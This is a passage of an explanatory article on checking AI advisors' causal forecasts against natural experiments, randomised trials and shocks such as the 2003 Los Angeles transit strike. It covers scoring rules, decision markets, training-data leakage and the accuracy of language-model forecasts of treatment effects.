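# Using natural experiments and sudden shocks to check the causal claims of AI advisors

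## What it means to score a causal forecast against a shock

Governments, grantmakers and companies now ask AI systems what would happen if they passed a law, funded a project or changed their chief executive. An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a decision-maker a causal forecast, which is a prediction of how taking an action would change an outcome compared with not taking it.

Causal forecasts are hard to check. Suppose an advisor tells a town that a subsidy will add 2,000 jobs. The town pays the subsidy and counts its jobs, but it still doesn't know whether the advisor was right, because it can't observe how many jobs it would have had that year without the subsidy. Economists can only estimate that number, which is called the counterfactual.

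Sudden outside events, such as a strike, a power failure or a supply cut-off, sometimes make causal effects easier to estimate because they change one thing abruptly and often affect only some people or places. Economists call a sudden change an exogenous shock when its cause is unrelated to the outcome they are studying. A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people, places or times and not others, much as an experiment would. If an advisor recorded a forecast before anyone had worked out what the event did, researchers can score the forecast against the estimated effect.

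### Two questions that sound alike

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome in worlds where something happens, whatever the cause. In ordinary English, it is almost impossible to tell from a causal forecast. For example, "What happens to unemployment if the bill passes?" could be a request for either.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example in its post *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. The writer asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for the probability that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave about 62% if US legislators pause the training of the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026, and about 8% if they don't.

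A policymaker who read these forecasts as causal would conclude that a pause makes catastrophe nearly eight times more likely. But the model's estimate of the chance of a pause was just 1.5%, and its explanation was that a world with one is "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock". On this account, the event that frightens politicians into pausing also causes the damage.

An invented example can reproduce Opus 5's two conditional forecasts even though the pause in it has no effect. Out of 10,000 possible futures, a shock strikes in 200. Congress passes a pause in 100 of the shock futures and in 50 of the 9,800 calm ones, or 1.5% overall. Disaster follows in 90% of shock futures and 7% of calm ones, whether or not Congress passes a pause. Of the 150 futures with a pause, about 94 contain a disaster, or 62%. Of the 9,850 without one, about 773 do, or 8%. Even if the pause prevented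 one disaster in five, the forecasts would still be 50% and 8%.

FutureSearch thinks the model answered well and the question was at fault, which seems right. The same confusion can also hide a real effect. The tool in FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* forecasts an outcome with and without a condition the user supplies. The company advises users that two nearly identical forecasts mean the condition has no bearing on the outcome. That inference can fail for a causal question. If a rescue package softens recessions but passes mainly when a recession is coming, the two forecasts could be nearly identical even though the package works.

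The company's remedy is a product it calls decision forecasts, which it offers as causal forecasts for a restricted class of questions. Four conditions have to hold:

- Someone specific is deciding. A forecaster who thinks about a committee soon starts asking what could have brought its members round.
- The decider supplies the context.
- The decision comes soon. Otherwise the forecaster has to reason about how the world will have changed by then.
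- The decision is hard to unmake. If legislators can pass next month what they rejected this month, "no legislation" partly means "legislation slightly later".

FutureSearch demands context because, it says, a forecaster has little to add without it. A stronger reason is that when a decider acts on private knowledge, the choice reveals some of that knowledge, and a forecaster who lacks it will treat the choice as evidence about the world.

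Where the conditions hold, FutureSearch adds a paragraph of instructions to its ordinary forecaster. The forecaster must imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and count all later consequences, including other people's reactions. As a rule of thumb, the company's documentation, FutureSearch's *Decision*, recommends asking for a decision forecast when you control the "if" and a conditional forecast when you only observe it. Grants are a good fit because they involve one funder, an application in hand and money that won't be returned. The pause is a poor fit, and FutureSearch acknowledges that it did not fix that example.

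Decision forecasts lack a score. FutureSearch cites a track record, but that record belongs to the underlying forecaster. For the causal reading, the company relies on its own review of the model's reasoning, which it found about as good as a great human forecaster's advice. That review is some evidence, but it can't establish whether the gap between two options is the right size, since a funder who gives $300,000 never learns what giving $0 would have produced.

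### The same fault in prediction markets

People who run prediction markets met this problem long before AI advisors existed. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. In a conditional market, the organiser cancels all bets and returns the money unless a stated condition is met. An organisation can use these markets to make decisions by running one on the outcome if it adopts a policy and another on the outcome if it doesn't, then choosing the option with the better price. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, by the economist Robin Hanson, traces this idea to his own 1999 article. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

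The blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that, without special care, conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies. Suppose traders think emissions are more likely to rise with a climate treaty than without one. The prices would look the same whether traders expected the treaty to backfire or expected it to do nothing but thought rising emissions would scare voters into demanding it. A real market that year, which used internet points as stakes, put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and, by implication, at 5.4% if it didn't. Traders might have expected the zone to lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, or they might have thought that leaders aggressive enough to declare it would also send in tanks.

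Dynomight reviews possible fixes, most of which statisticians already use on observational data. One is to bet on an outcome well after the decision, such as a company's share price two years from now, conditional on the board firing the chief executive this month. A later fall in the price can't have caused the firing, but the two could still share a hidden cause, such as a new owner who hates the chief executive and also means to wreck the firm. Another fix, which Dynomight advises against, is to run separate markets for recession and no recession. This works only if the organiser thinks of every confounder and leaves out everything the decision itself affects.

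Randomising always works, even if the decision has only a one-in-twenty chance of being randomised. The decision-maker announces a roll of a twenty-sided die. On 1 to 19, the organiser cancels all bets and the decision-maker chooses freely, using the prices if they like. On 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Because bets count only when the coin decides, traders have no reason to price in what a deliberate choice would reveal.

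The alternative is to wait for randomization to occur naturally. Dynomight credits Hanson with the example of a market on the risk of war under each presidential candidate. The market takes effect only if the vote is nearly tied, so that something close to chance decides the winner.

How much this bias matters in practice is still disputed. Hanson replies that it arises only when traders set prices, then new information arrives, and then someone uses that information to decide. To avoid this, he would let insiders trade and have decision-makers announce the timing of a decision just before making it. Prices conditional on random decisions also avoid the bias.

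Manifold users tested a case that Dynomight had designed to expose the bias. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails, and traders would learn which a day before the market closed. The organiser would then toss only the coin with the higher price and cancel the other market. Given what anyone knew at the start, A was more likely to land heads. Traders still pushed B to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. They had good reason to, because if B turned out to be all tails, its market would be cancelled and they would get their money back. Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased. He says organisers should avoid having information like this arrive after trading starts but before the decision, if need be by adding "wait" as an option and running a fresh market before each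 possible decision date.

The case for occasional randomising is supported by a theorem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy for forecasters only if every available action has some chance of being chosen. In their example, a manager is choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%, while an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can earn only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A, so the expert has an incentive to understate B's chances. To remove that incentive, the manager gives every action a nonzero probability, and the market divides the score by the probability of the action chosen. The score for an action with a one-in-twenty chance is therefore multiplied by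 twenty when that action is chosen. The expert's expected reward then no longer depends on which action is likely.

As the probabilities shrink, rewards vary more widely and the organiser's worst-case loss grows. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) aims to avoid this problem. A hostile essay, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, adds that markets which seldom settle are cheap to manipulate. In its example, the bets stand 1% of the time, and otherwise officials choose the option with the higher price four times in five. A contractor could then commit about 160 times the value of a contract to distorting the price before expecting to lose money. Defenders of the scheme reply that the organiser can increase the subsidy in proportion, so that traders who correct a false price earn as much on average as before.

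An AI advisor has the same scoring problem, even though it places no bets. If its record covers only the actions people took, nobody can tell how good its forecasts about other actions were. Few governments will randomize important decisions, and Dynomight hopes NATO never decides on a no-fly zone that way. But governments can still learn from cases where chance, or something close to it, determined the action.

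### What a shock lets economists estimate

In the usual notation, every person, firm or town has two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the exposure and Y(0) without it. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in the 1970s. The causal effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but one of the two is always missing, so researchers estimate average effects instead. If chance decides who gets the exposure, the exposed and unexposed groups are alike on average, and researchers can use the unexposed group's average outcome to estimate the exposed group's average Y(0).

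The notation also pins down what goes wrong with a pair of conditional forecasts. Their difference splits into two parts:

conditional gap = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among the exposed + (average Y(0) among the exposed − average Y(0) among the unexposed)

The first part is a causal effect. The part in brackets is selection, the amount by which the two groups would have differed anyway. In the toy version of the AI pause, the causal effect is zero and all 54 percentage points come from selection.

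The bracket is zero when the exposure is exogenous, meaning that whatever caused the exposure is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Bit by Bit's *Natural experiments*, part of a textbook on social research, illustrates this with the US draft lottery of the Vietnam War. Officials drew birth dates from a glass jar, and the government called up men born on 195 of the dates but not those born on the other 171. The draw was unrelated to men's earning power, so if the two groups' average earnings later differed by more than chance would produce, the draft must have caused the difference.

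Few natural experiments are that clean. Bit by Bit also describes Mas and Moretti's study of supermarket cashiers, which found that working alongside faster colleagues made a cashier faster. Shifts were not assigned by lottery, so the researchers had to argue that the schedule mixed fast and slow workers as if at random. Confidence in the result depends on how plausible that claim is. Strikes and blackouts also have causes, so it matters whether those causes affect the outcome other than through the strike or blackout itself.

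### Four designs

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed one. If shop sales in a town that loses its rail link fall from 100 to 90, while sales in a similar town that keeps its link rise from 80 to 84 (invented figures), the estimated effect is −10 − 4 = −14. The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the shock, sales in both towns would have changed by the same amount. Analysts check whether sales in the two towns moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this doesn't prove that they would have kept moving together without the shock.

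Regression discontinuity in time needs no unexposed group. The analyst fits the trend in an outcome before the shock and again after it, and takes the jump between the two trends at the moment of the shock as the effect. This assumes that nothing else relevant changed at that moment and that the outcome would otherwise have continued smoothly. If people saw the event coming and adjusted early, their behavior will bias the estimate.

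A synthetic control suits a single large exposed unit, such as a country. The analyst builds a weighted mix of unexposed countries that closely tracked the exposed one before the shock, and treats the gap that opens afterwards as the effect. This works if the mix would have kept tracking the exposed country without the shock, and if the shock did not affect the countries in the mix. The second condition is hard to defend when the shock is global. With only one exposed country, the analyst also can't calculate an ordinary standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimated effect). Analysts commonly repeat the analysis as if each unexposed country had been the exposed one, to see how large a gap arises by chance.

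Analysts use instrumental variables when a shock changes how likely people are to be exposed to something but doesn't fully determine who is. In the draft lottery, some called men got exemptions and some uncalled men volunteered. The analyst therefore divides the earnings gap between called and uncalled men by the gap in their rates of service. If called men earned $300 a year less and were 15 percentage points more likely to serve (again, invented figures), the estimated effect of serving is −$2,000 a year. This estimate assumes that the lottery affected earnings only through military service, and men who stayed in college to avoid the draft would violate that assumption. In the original 1990 study, Joshua Angrist concluded that white veterans earned about 15% less than comparable non-veterans.

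Each design measures a somewhat different effect, and the forecast has to be about the same effect. A jump at the moment of the shock measures the immediate effect, so it can't be used to score a forecast of losses over a year. The draft estimate applies to men who served because of the lottery, and provides little evidence about those who would have enlisted anyway.

### The scoring rule

Write f for the forecast and e for the estimated effect. The score is the squared error, (f − e)², and lower is better. Part of it is not the forecaster's fault, because the estimate misses the true effect by some chance error, whose typical size is the standard error, SE. If the estimate is right on average, and its error is unrelated to the forecast, the expected score is the forecast's true squared error plus SE². Anyone who wants to know how accurate the forecaster is in absolute terms therefore subtracts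 it:

adjusted score = (f − e)² − SE²

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) applies this rule to AI forecasts of economic studies, most of them randomised trials, and averages the results, weighting each paper equally. The rule is meant for averages because a single forecast that lands close to a noisy estimate gets a negative adjusted score, which is meaningless on its own.

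The score uses squared error rather than absolute error because the answer key is noisy. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) shows that the Bregman losses, a family that includes squared error, are the scoring rules that still compare two forecasters fairly when a stand-in replaces the truth. If the stand-in is right on average, the expected difference between the forecasters' scores under these losses is exactly what it would be against the truth, which absolute error does not guarantee.

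Scoring by absolute error can favor a wrong forecast over a correct one, even when the estimate used for scoring is right on average. Suppose the true effect is 0 and the estimate has an 80% chance of being −1 and a 20% chance of being +4, so it averages 0. The correct forecast of 0 has an average absolute error of 1.6, while a wrong forecast of −1 has an average of only 1.0. With squared error, the correct forecast does better, averaging 4 against 5 for the wrong one. That difference of 1 is the same as if both forecasts were scored against the true effect.

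That protection holds only on average, and one shock supplies one estimate. For two forecasts f1 and f2 of the same effect, the e² terms cancel:

(f1 − e)² − (f2 − e)² = (f1 − f2)(f1 + f2 − 2e)

The sign of the difference between the two scores depends only on which side of the midpoint, (f1 + f2)/2, the estimate e falls. The forecast on the same side as e scores better. Subtracting SE² from both scores doesn't change the ranking.

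In an invented example, two advisors forecast how a port closure will change a food price. One forecasts a 5% increase and the other a 25% increase. Economists later estimate that the closure raised the price by 18%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points.

| | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | +5 | +25 |
| Squared error against +18 | 169 | 49 |
| Less the squared standard error (16) | 153 | 33 |

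The contest was closer than a reader would probably guess from the scores of 169 and 49. The estimate is only 3 points above the midpoint between the forecasts, 15, which is less than one standard error. If the estimate is more than 3 points too high, the true effect is below 15 and the first advisor was nearer. The chance of that is about 23%, assuming normally distributed errors and no other knowledge of the effect. The score gap of 120 is also smaller than its standard error, which is 2 × 20 × 4 = 160.

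More precise estimates make it easier to tell good forecasts from worse ones, as Hoga and Dimitriadis found when they used a better measure of US economic growth to compare growth forecasts. It is also easier when the advisors disagree by a lot. Even when one of them is exactly right, the two forecasts have to lie about 3.3 standard errors apart for the right one to score better 95 times in 100.

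The standard error accounts for chance but not for bias. If the two towns' sales were not on parallel trends, the estimate is biased, and a bias of 3 points would reverse the ranking in the example. Using the same flawed design on more shocks may not average the bias away.

### A mechanism and a plan

Even when the estimate is precise and unbiased, the shock differs from what the client asks about. A shock tests a mechanism, such as how losing a service leads to lost output. The client usually asks about a planned action, which is announced, may include exemptions, and leads people to draw conclusions from the fact that somebody chose it.

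FutureSearch instructs its forecaster to count other people's reactions as part of the effect, noting that a public funding decision signals conviction and can attract other funders. A laboratory that got the same money by accident would send no such signal, so an advisor might predict the effect of the windfall perfectly and still be wrong about the grant. FutureSearch also lets users replace the assumptions, for instance by stipulating that no other funder steps in when they decline an application, and each set of assumptions defines a different causal forecast.

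Even when a shock picks an outcome almost at random, it can have other effects. Dynomight raises this problem with the market that counts only nearly tied elections. If one candidate tends to dispute results, a narrow win for the opponent could set off riots, and foreign adversaries might use the chaos to start a war. The opponent would then look like the more dangerous president, even though they would be the safer one after any clear result.

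## Randomised trials: how accurate AI forecasts of treatment effects are

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, such as a cash payment or an AI tutor, so the reported effect is about the best check economics can offer on an AI advisor's forecast. If an advisor forecasts these effects badly, there is little reason to trust its claims about the effects of a strike or a blackout.

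Recent models predict treatment effects fairly well, on average, when researchers describe a planned trial and ask for the effect. Having a model play the participants one by one is much less reliable.

### Asking for the effect

Economists often register a trial before they have results by publishing a dated record of the treatment, the outcomes and the planned analysis. Vivalt turned these registrations into forecasting questions. The search began with 100 candidate records from the American Economic Association's trial registry and the Open Science Framework, a general archive for research plans. It yielded 39 papers whose registrations were detailed enough and whose findings first became public in 2026.

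Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the registrations, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, checked them. Neither model was given the results papers. One question was how many percentage points a group of pricing schemes would add to the chance that a shop visitor buys something. The two models produced 14,103 questions, but most had no matching number in the finished papers. Vivalt paired the rest with reported results and checked whether each result answered its question. Vivalt made these checks without seeing the forecasts, so that no question could be dropped because its forecast was bad. After this and other screens, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

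Six models then forecast the effects without web access. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data include little or nothing. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is April 30, 2026, so it was scored on 862 questions from 21 papers.

Vivalt measures errors in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely an outcome varies from person to person. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, which is 0.8 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Its mean error was higher, at 0.098 SD, because some misses were much bigger. The table compares Astra's mean squared error with those of two simple rules, before and after subtracting the trials' chance error.

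| Forecast | Mean squared error | After subtracting chance error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Always zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The last column covers only the 538 questions, from 19 papers, that had standard errors. On these, Astra's squared error was about 62% lower than that of always predicting zero. After taking square roots, its typical miss was about 0.12 SD, compared with a typical effect of about 0.20 SD. Forecasts this accurate are useful for choosing between programmes, but they leave much uncertainty about the actual effect. Much of the error comes from a few papers on which the models did badly.

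Always predicting zero is an easy baseline to beat. A funder considering a cash transfer would look at earlier cash transfers, so Vivalt also tried a version of this, using older evaluations that covered 47 pairings of a programme with an outcome. Predicting each study from the others in its pairing gave a mean squared error of 0.095. Effects in the older studies were larger, though, and rescaling them to match the new ones reduces the error to 0.035. Astra's error is still lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

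The models also gave ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. The oldest model, GPT-5.1, was overconfident, and its ranges contained the effect 65% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so the width of a range can help a decision-maker who can't check a forecast judge when to distrust it.

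Vivalt names several limitations. The sample contains only results that could be standardised and matched to a question. Well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast, and models tended to do better on longer descriptions. Some researchers may also have revised their plans after seeing results, in which case the plans could contain hints about those results.

Another weakness is that the questions are spread unevenly across papers. Two papers, one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and one on racial discrimination by nursing homes, supply 594 of Astra's 862 questions. Both registrations included pilot findings, and the nursing-home plan gave racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points on three outcomes. Weighting papers equally stops these two from dominating the average. Vivalt also reran the analysis without any paper whose plan reported pilot findings. Astra's error rose only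 to 0.023, against 0.038 for the mean of other papers, so the advantage doesn't depend on the pilots, though this comparison uses only 251 questions from 18 papers.

Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with experts forecasting the same trials. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison with experts in *Can large language models help predict results*. They asked GPT-4 to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the forecasts of GPT-3.5, the previous model.

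### Playing the participants

A model can also stand in for the people in a trial. The researcher describes a person to the model, shows it what that person would have seen in the treatment or control group, and records its answer. The researcher repeats this many times, and the forecast effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to forecast 469 effects from 70 preregistered survey experiments, which had 119,330 participants in nationally representative samples of Americans. The forecasts were strongly correlated with the actual effects, about as strongly as pooled human forecasts were, and the correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's cutoff. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments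 Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), used a slightly different set of effects and reported a correlation of 0.85, or 0.90 for unpublished studies. For a second set of experiments, 15 megastudies that each tested many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The forecasts were also too large. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the study, puts them at around twice the real effects. Doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged, but it can greatly increase the squared error. If the true effect is 3 and the forecast is 6, the squared error is 9, the same as for a forecast of 0. A forecaster who predicted exactly twice the true size of every effect would therefore have a perfect correlation, but the same squared error as someone who always predicted no effect.

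If the exaggeration is stable, users can correct for it by halving the forecasts. It also matters less to someone who only wants to know which of ten messages works best, but a government deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect. Bickley reports that averaging AI and human forecasts gave more accurate results than either source alone.

### When realistic answers give wrong effects

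Researchers who simulate participants with language models often check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether that check works. It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant.

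The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as accurate as two ordinary regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. On treatment effects, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. The comparison is harsh on the models because the regressions had learned from real participants' answers, which nobody has before running a trial. It still shows that methods with similar accuracy on individual answers can differ widely in accuracy on treatment effects.

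More worryingly, the prompt that gave Li and Ji the most realistic responses of any they took forward made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. This prompt showed each model the answers of six similar real people. With it, Claude 3 Haiku's error for pro-environmental action rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which had the model reason through a person's values, beliefs and norms, improved the effect estimates in eight of nine cases, but a researcher choosing by realism wouldn't have consistently picked it. Across countries, realism and accuracy on effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10.

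Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, looked closely at two trials of ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination rates. The Swedish trial randomised 8,286 adults and offered some of them 200 kronor (about $24) for a first dose. The Ghanaian trial randomised whole villages to different videos, two of which offered about $3 or $10. Official records showed who had been vaccinated. The team simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open models. They also trained the open models further on relevant data.

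After training on 87,680 records from related trials and surveys, but none from the trial itself, the four open models forecast effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points for the Swedish payment. The effect in the part of the sample that the team held back for scoring was 4.7 points.

The team then trained the models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the real trial. Most of the simulated vaccination rates now fell within sampling error of the real ones, but the simulated effects were mostly copies of the pilot's effects, including its chance errors. In Ghana, the models had largely memorised which pilot villages vaccinated, which did not help them predict vaccination in other villages. Across the Swedish treatments, the pilot-trained models had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for forecasting no effect from any treatment and 1.7 for repeating the pilot's estimates.

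Those numbers don't prove that the models had no predictive skill. Batistoni and colleagues calculated that chance alone could give a forecaster who knew the true effects an error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The errors of all the pilot-trained models fell within those limits, and so did the error of the forecast of no effect. Randomisation removes bias from the measured effects but not noise, and a single trial of this size can't distinguish a good forecaster from one with no skill. Vivalt could detect a difference only by averaging over many papers.

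### Why the findings differ

This is probably partly because simulation is a harder way to estimate an effect. The forecast is a small difference between two large numbers, and their errors may not cancel. In Sweden, GPT-4o misjudged vaccination rates by 10 to 16 percentage points, but its errors were similar with and without the payment, so its estimate of the payment's effect was a sensible 4.2 points. One of the open models predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated regardless of the intervention. That was far from the actual rate in Sweden, but it scored as well as any other forecast of no effect. A model asked to forecast the effect directly can start from the fact that most such effects are small.

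Accuracy also depends on the outcome being forecast. Ashokkumar and colleagues studied survey experiments, in which people read something and then answer questions. A language model can read the same text and give the same kind of answer. Vaccination, by contrast, requires someone to go to a clinic. In Li and Ji's data, the errors were largest for the only outcome that required action, completing a task to get trees planted. The correlation between climate beliefs and doing the task was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations, which overstated how closely people's actions follow their stated beliefs.

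Li and Ji suspect that the models partly infer behavior from attitudes. That seems plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The values-and-norms prompt raised the correlation between the two to 0.75 but gave the best effect estimates overall, and telling the model to link them less closely improved the estimates for one treatment and worsened them for another. Models can also sometimes forecast effects on behavior, since Vivalt's sample includes purchases and replies from nursing homes as well as survey answers, though the headline figures pool them all.

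A language model can be much more informative about one outcome than about another that looks similar. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, estimated how much survey data an ordinary machine-learning method would need to match a language model's predictions about American households. It needed about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for homeownership. The model was predicting outcomes rather than treatment effects, but the difference is a reason not to assume that accuracy on one topic carries over to another.

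The models also differ in age and strength. Li and Ji used small models, and the GPT-4o version in the vaccination study dates from May 2024. In Vivalt's comparison, stronger models tended to forecast better, and most of the difference was between GPT-5.1 and the newer models. Vivalt ran no simulations, and neither of the critical studies asked its models for the effect directly, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the models. The direct forecasts are more relevant to someone choosing an advisor today, because people usually ask for advice directly.

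### Forecasts of things the model has already read

Accurate forecasts are little evidence of a model's predictive ability if its training data contain the study's results, because the model may just be reproducing them. Researchers call this problem leakage.

Finance researchers have measured the problem most thoroughly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading systems, describes one study in which models could reproduce exact past values of economic indicators and share indexes from before their training cutoff, but none from after it. In another, the risk-adjusted returns of AI trading agents fell by 51% to 62% when the agents were tested on data from after the cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) scores how much a model appears to have learned about an outcome in training. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023, the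 average score was clearly positive before that date and fell to almost zero in the following year.

The studies in the trading survey found that telling a model to ignore whatever it learned later did not help, but training it only on earlier text did. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) trains models on text up to a chosen historical date and tests them by asking about 2,344 events from before and after it. The models' knowledge generally stopped at their dates, although a model can fail to recall an event that was in its training data. Economists could ask such a model about an old strike or embargo, but its score would be weak evidence about the advisor a ministry uses now, because that advisor is a different model.

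Leakage doesn't always produce a good score. OLMo 2, one of the open models in the vaccination study, has public training data, which Batistoni and colleagues searched. They found text from the Swedish paper, but OLMo 2 did not reproduce its results. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same search for GPT-4o. Its estimate of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment matches the published figure rather than the 4.7 in the held-out sample, which weakly suggests that it memorised the result, but outsiders can't check. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using these systems, argues that a model's measured accuracy supports conclusions only if the researcher has some guarantee about the training data.

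Vivalt guarded against leakage mainly with the cutoff date, and also searched for earlier disclosures. Some results had appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and press interviews, sometimes well before the paper. Vivalt dropped any paper with a possible disclosure. The models reported recalling no results from the remaining 39 papers, but did recall some from the excluded ones. When Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best, every model was still more accurate than the mean of the other papers, which is good evidence that leakage isn't the main explanation for the models' accuracy.

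The same protection is harder to arrange for shocks. Researchers usually keep a trial's results private until they release them, but newspapers report a transit strike the next morning. A model trained on that coverage has data on how bad the traffic got, even if no economist has yet estimated the strike's effect. The training cutoff therefore has to fall before the shock itself, not just before the estimate is published. This rules out every famous past shock as a clean test of today's models. For GPT-6 Astra, only the few shocks since the end of April 2026 qualify.

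### What trials leave out

Of Vivalt's 39 papers, 37 used some form of randomisation and two used difference-in-differences. One of those two studied school phone bans enforced with lockable pouches, and the other studied rules that stop Americans from buying sugary drinks with food aid. They account for 49 of the 1,459 questions. Astra's set included 14 of them, all about sugary drinks, because the phone-ban results came out before its cutoff.

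Both studies examine rules that officials chose and that didn't apply to many schools and shoppers, rather than an event that hits a whole economy at once. A trial depends even more on an unaffected comparison group, so it mostly measures what a treatment does while everything around it stays the same. Coaching a few hundred job seekers doesn't change wages, but coaching every job seeker in a country might, and some of the people who find work will have taken jobs that others would have got. An AI advisor could therefore be excellent at forecasting the results of a trial but unable to forecast the effects of a national programme.

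Trials are also numerous and somewhat alike, so a model can do fairly well by predicting a typical effect. When a country suddenly loses its main fuel supplier, there are few other cases to average, and the effect may be far larger than any in a trial registry. The models' ranges were about right for trials but might be much too narrow for such a shock. Researchers have scored AI forecasts about rule changes on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, against an estimated counterfactual, but those forecasts also concern a single platform.

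## The 2003 Los Angeles transit strike

A transit strike changes a whole city's traffic at once, which most trials don't. The 2003 strike in Los Angeles let economists choose between two causal models whose predictions differed almost sixfold.

The question was how much public transit relieves road congestion. Transit accounts for about 1% of the miles Americans travel, but it received 23% of federal spending on highways and transit in 2010. In 2008, 67% of voters in Los Angeles County backed spending $26 billion on transit over 30 years. Anderson (2013), in *Subways, Strikes, and Slowdowns*, suggests that people who rarely use transit vote for it because they hope it will reduce traffic. Most earlier research had concluded that transit has little effect on congestion.

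### Two models of who rides

Anderson derives the earlier answer from averages, using the inputs to Parry and Small's *Should Urban Transit Subsidies Be Reduced?* (2009). Each rush-hour mile on transit keeps about 0.9 passenger miles off the roads. Traffic delays drivers by an average of 0.5 minutes per mile compared with an empty road. An extra car adds more than that to other drivers' total travel time, because delay rises steeply as a road fills, and typical estimates put the added time at 3.7 times the average delay. Multiplying 0.9, 0.5 and 3.7 shows that each mile on transit saves other people about 1.7 minutes. Los Angeles had about 1.07 billion of those transit miles a year and 69.5 billion passenger miles by car, so the saving is roughly 0.025 minutes per mile driven, or 5% of the average delay.

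Anderson objects that transit riders aren't average commuters. Most people are better off driving, so those who take transit tend to have a reason, such as living near a station or facing a badly congested drive. If transit stops, the people with congested drives go back to the roads where one more car adds the most delay.

To see how much this matters, Anderson built a model in which each commuter chooses driving or transit, whichever takes less time and money combined. An hour of walking, waiting or sitting in traffic counts as 1.8 ordinary hours. In one version, every driver faces the average delay of 0.5 minutes per mile. In the other, the average is the same but delays vary widely, and the slowest 1% of trips move at 11.5 miles per hour or less. For each version, Anderson adjusted how far people live from transit until the model produced the correct shares of rush-hour travel on rail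 (0.4%) and buses (1.2%). Then he moved all the transit riders into cars.

With uniform delays, the average delay rises by 0.032 minutes per mile, or 6%, which is close to the earlier answer. With varied delays, it rises by 0.189 minutes per mile, or 38%, and the rail riders would face delays of about 3.2 minutes per mile if they drove. With the same factor of 3.7, each mile a car travels on a road like that adds about 12 minutes of delay for other drivers, compared with just under 2 minutes on an average road.

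Some evidence for varied delays does not depend on the strike. The uniform version gives the right number of rail riders only if 51% of commuters live within two miles of a rail line. The varied version gives it at 30%, which is closer to the true figure of about 26%.

### Thirty-five days without transit

On October 14, 2003, mechanics at the county's transit authority walked out in a dispute over a health care fund. Drivers, clerks and supervisors refused to cross the picket line, and nearly all of the authority's buses and trains stopped for 35 days. On a normal weekday, passengers boarded the trains about 200,000 times and the buses about 1.1 million times.

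A court had banned the strike for 60 days, and it began on the first business day after the ban ran out. Its timing was therefore close to exogenous, even though the strike itself had obvious causes. This matters because a union that wanted attention might strike when it expected traffic to be bad anyway, which would make the strike look more damaging than it was.

Detectors buried in California's freeways record vehicle speeds. Anderson took hourly speeds for the weekday rush hours, which he defined broadly as 7 to 10 a.m. and 2 to 8 p.m., and converted them into minutes of delay per mile. He then used regression discontinuity in time, with 28 days of data on each side of the strike's start.

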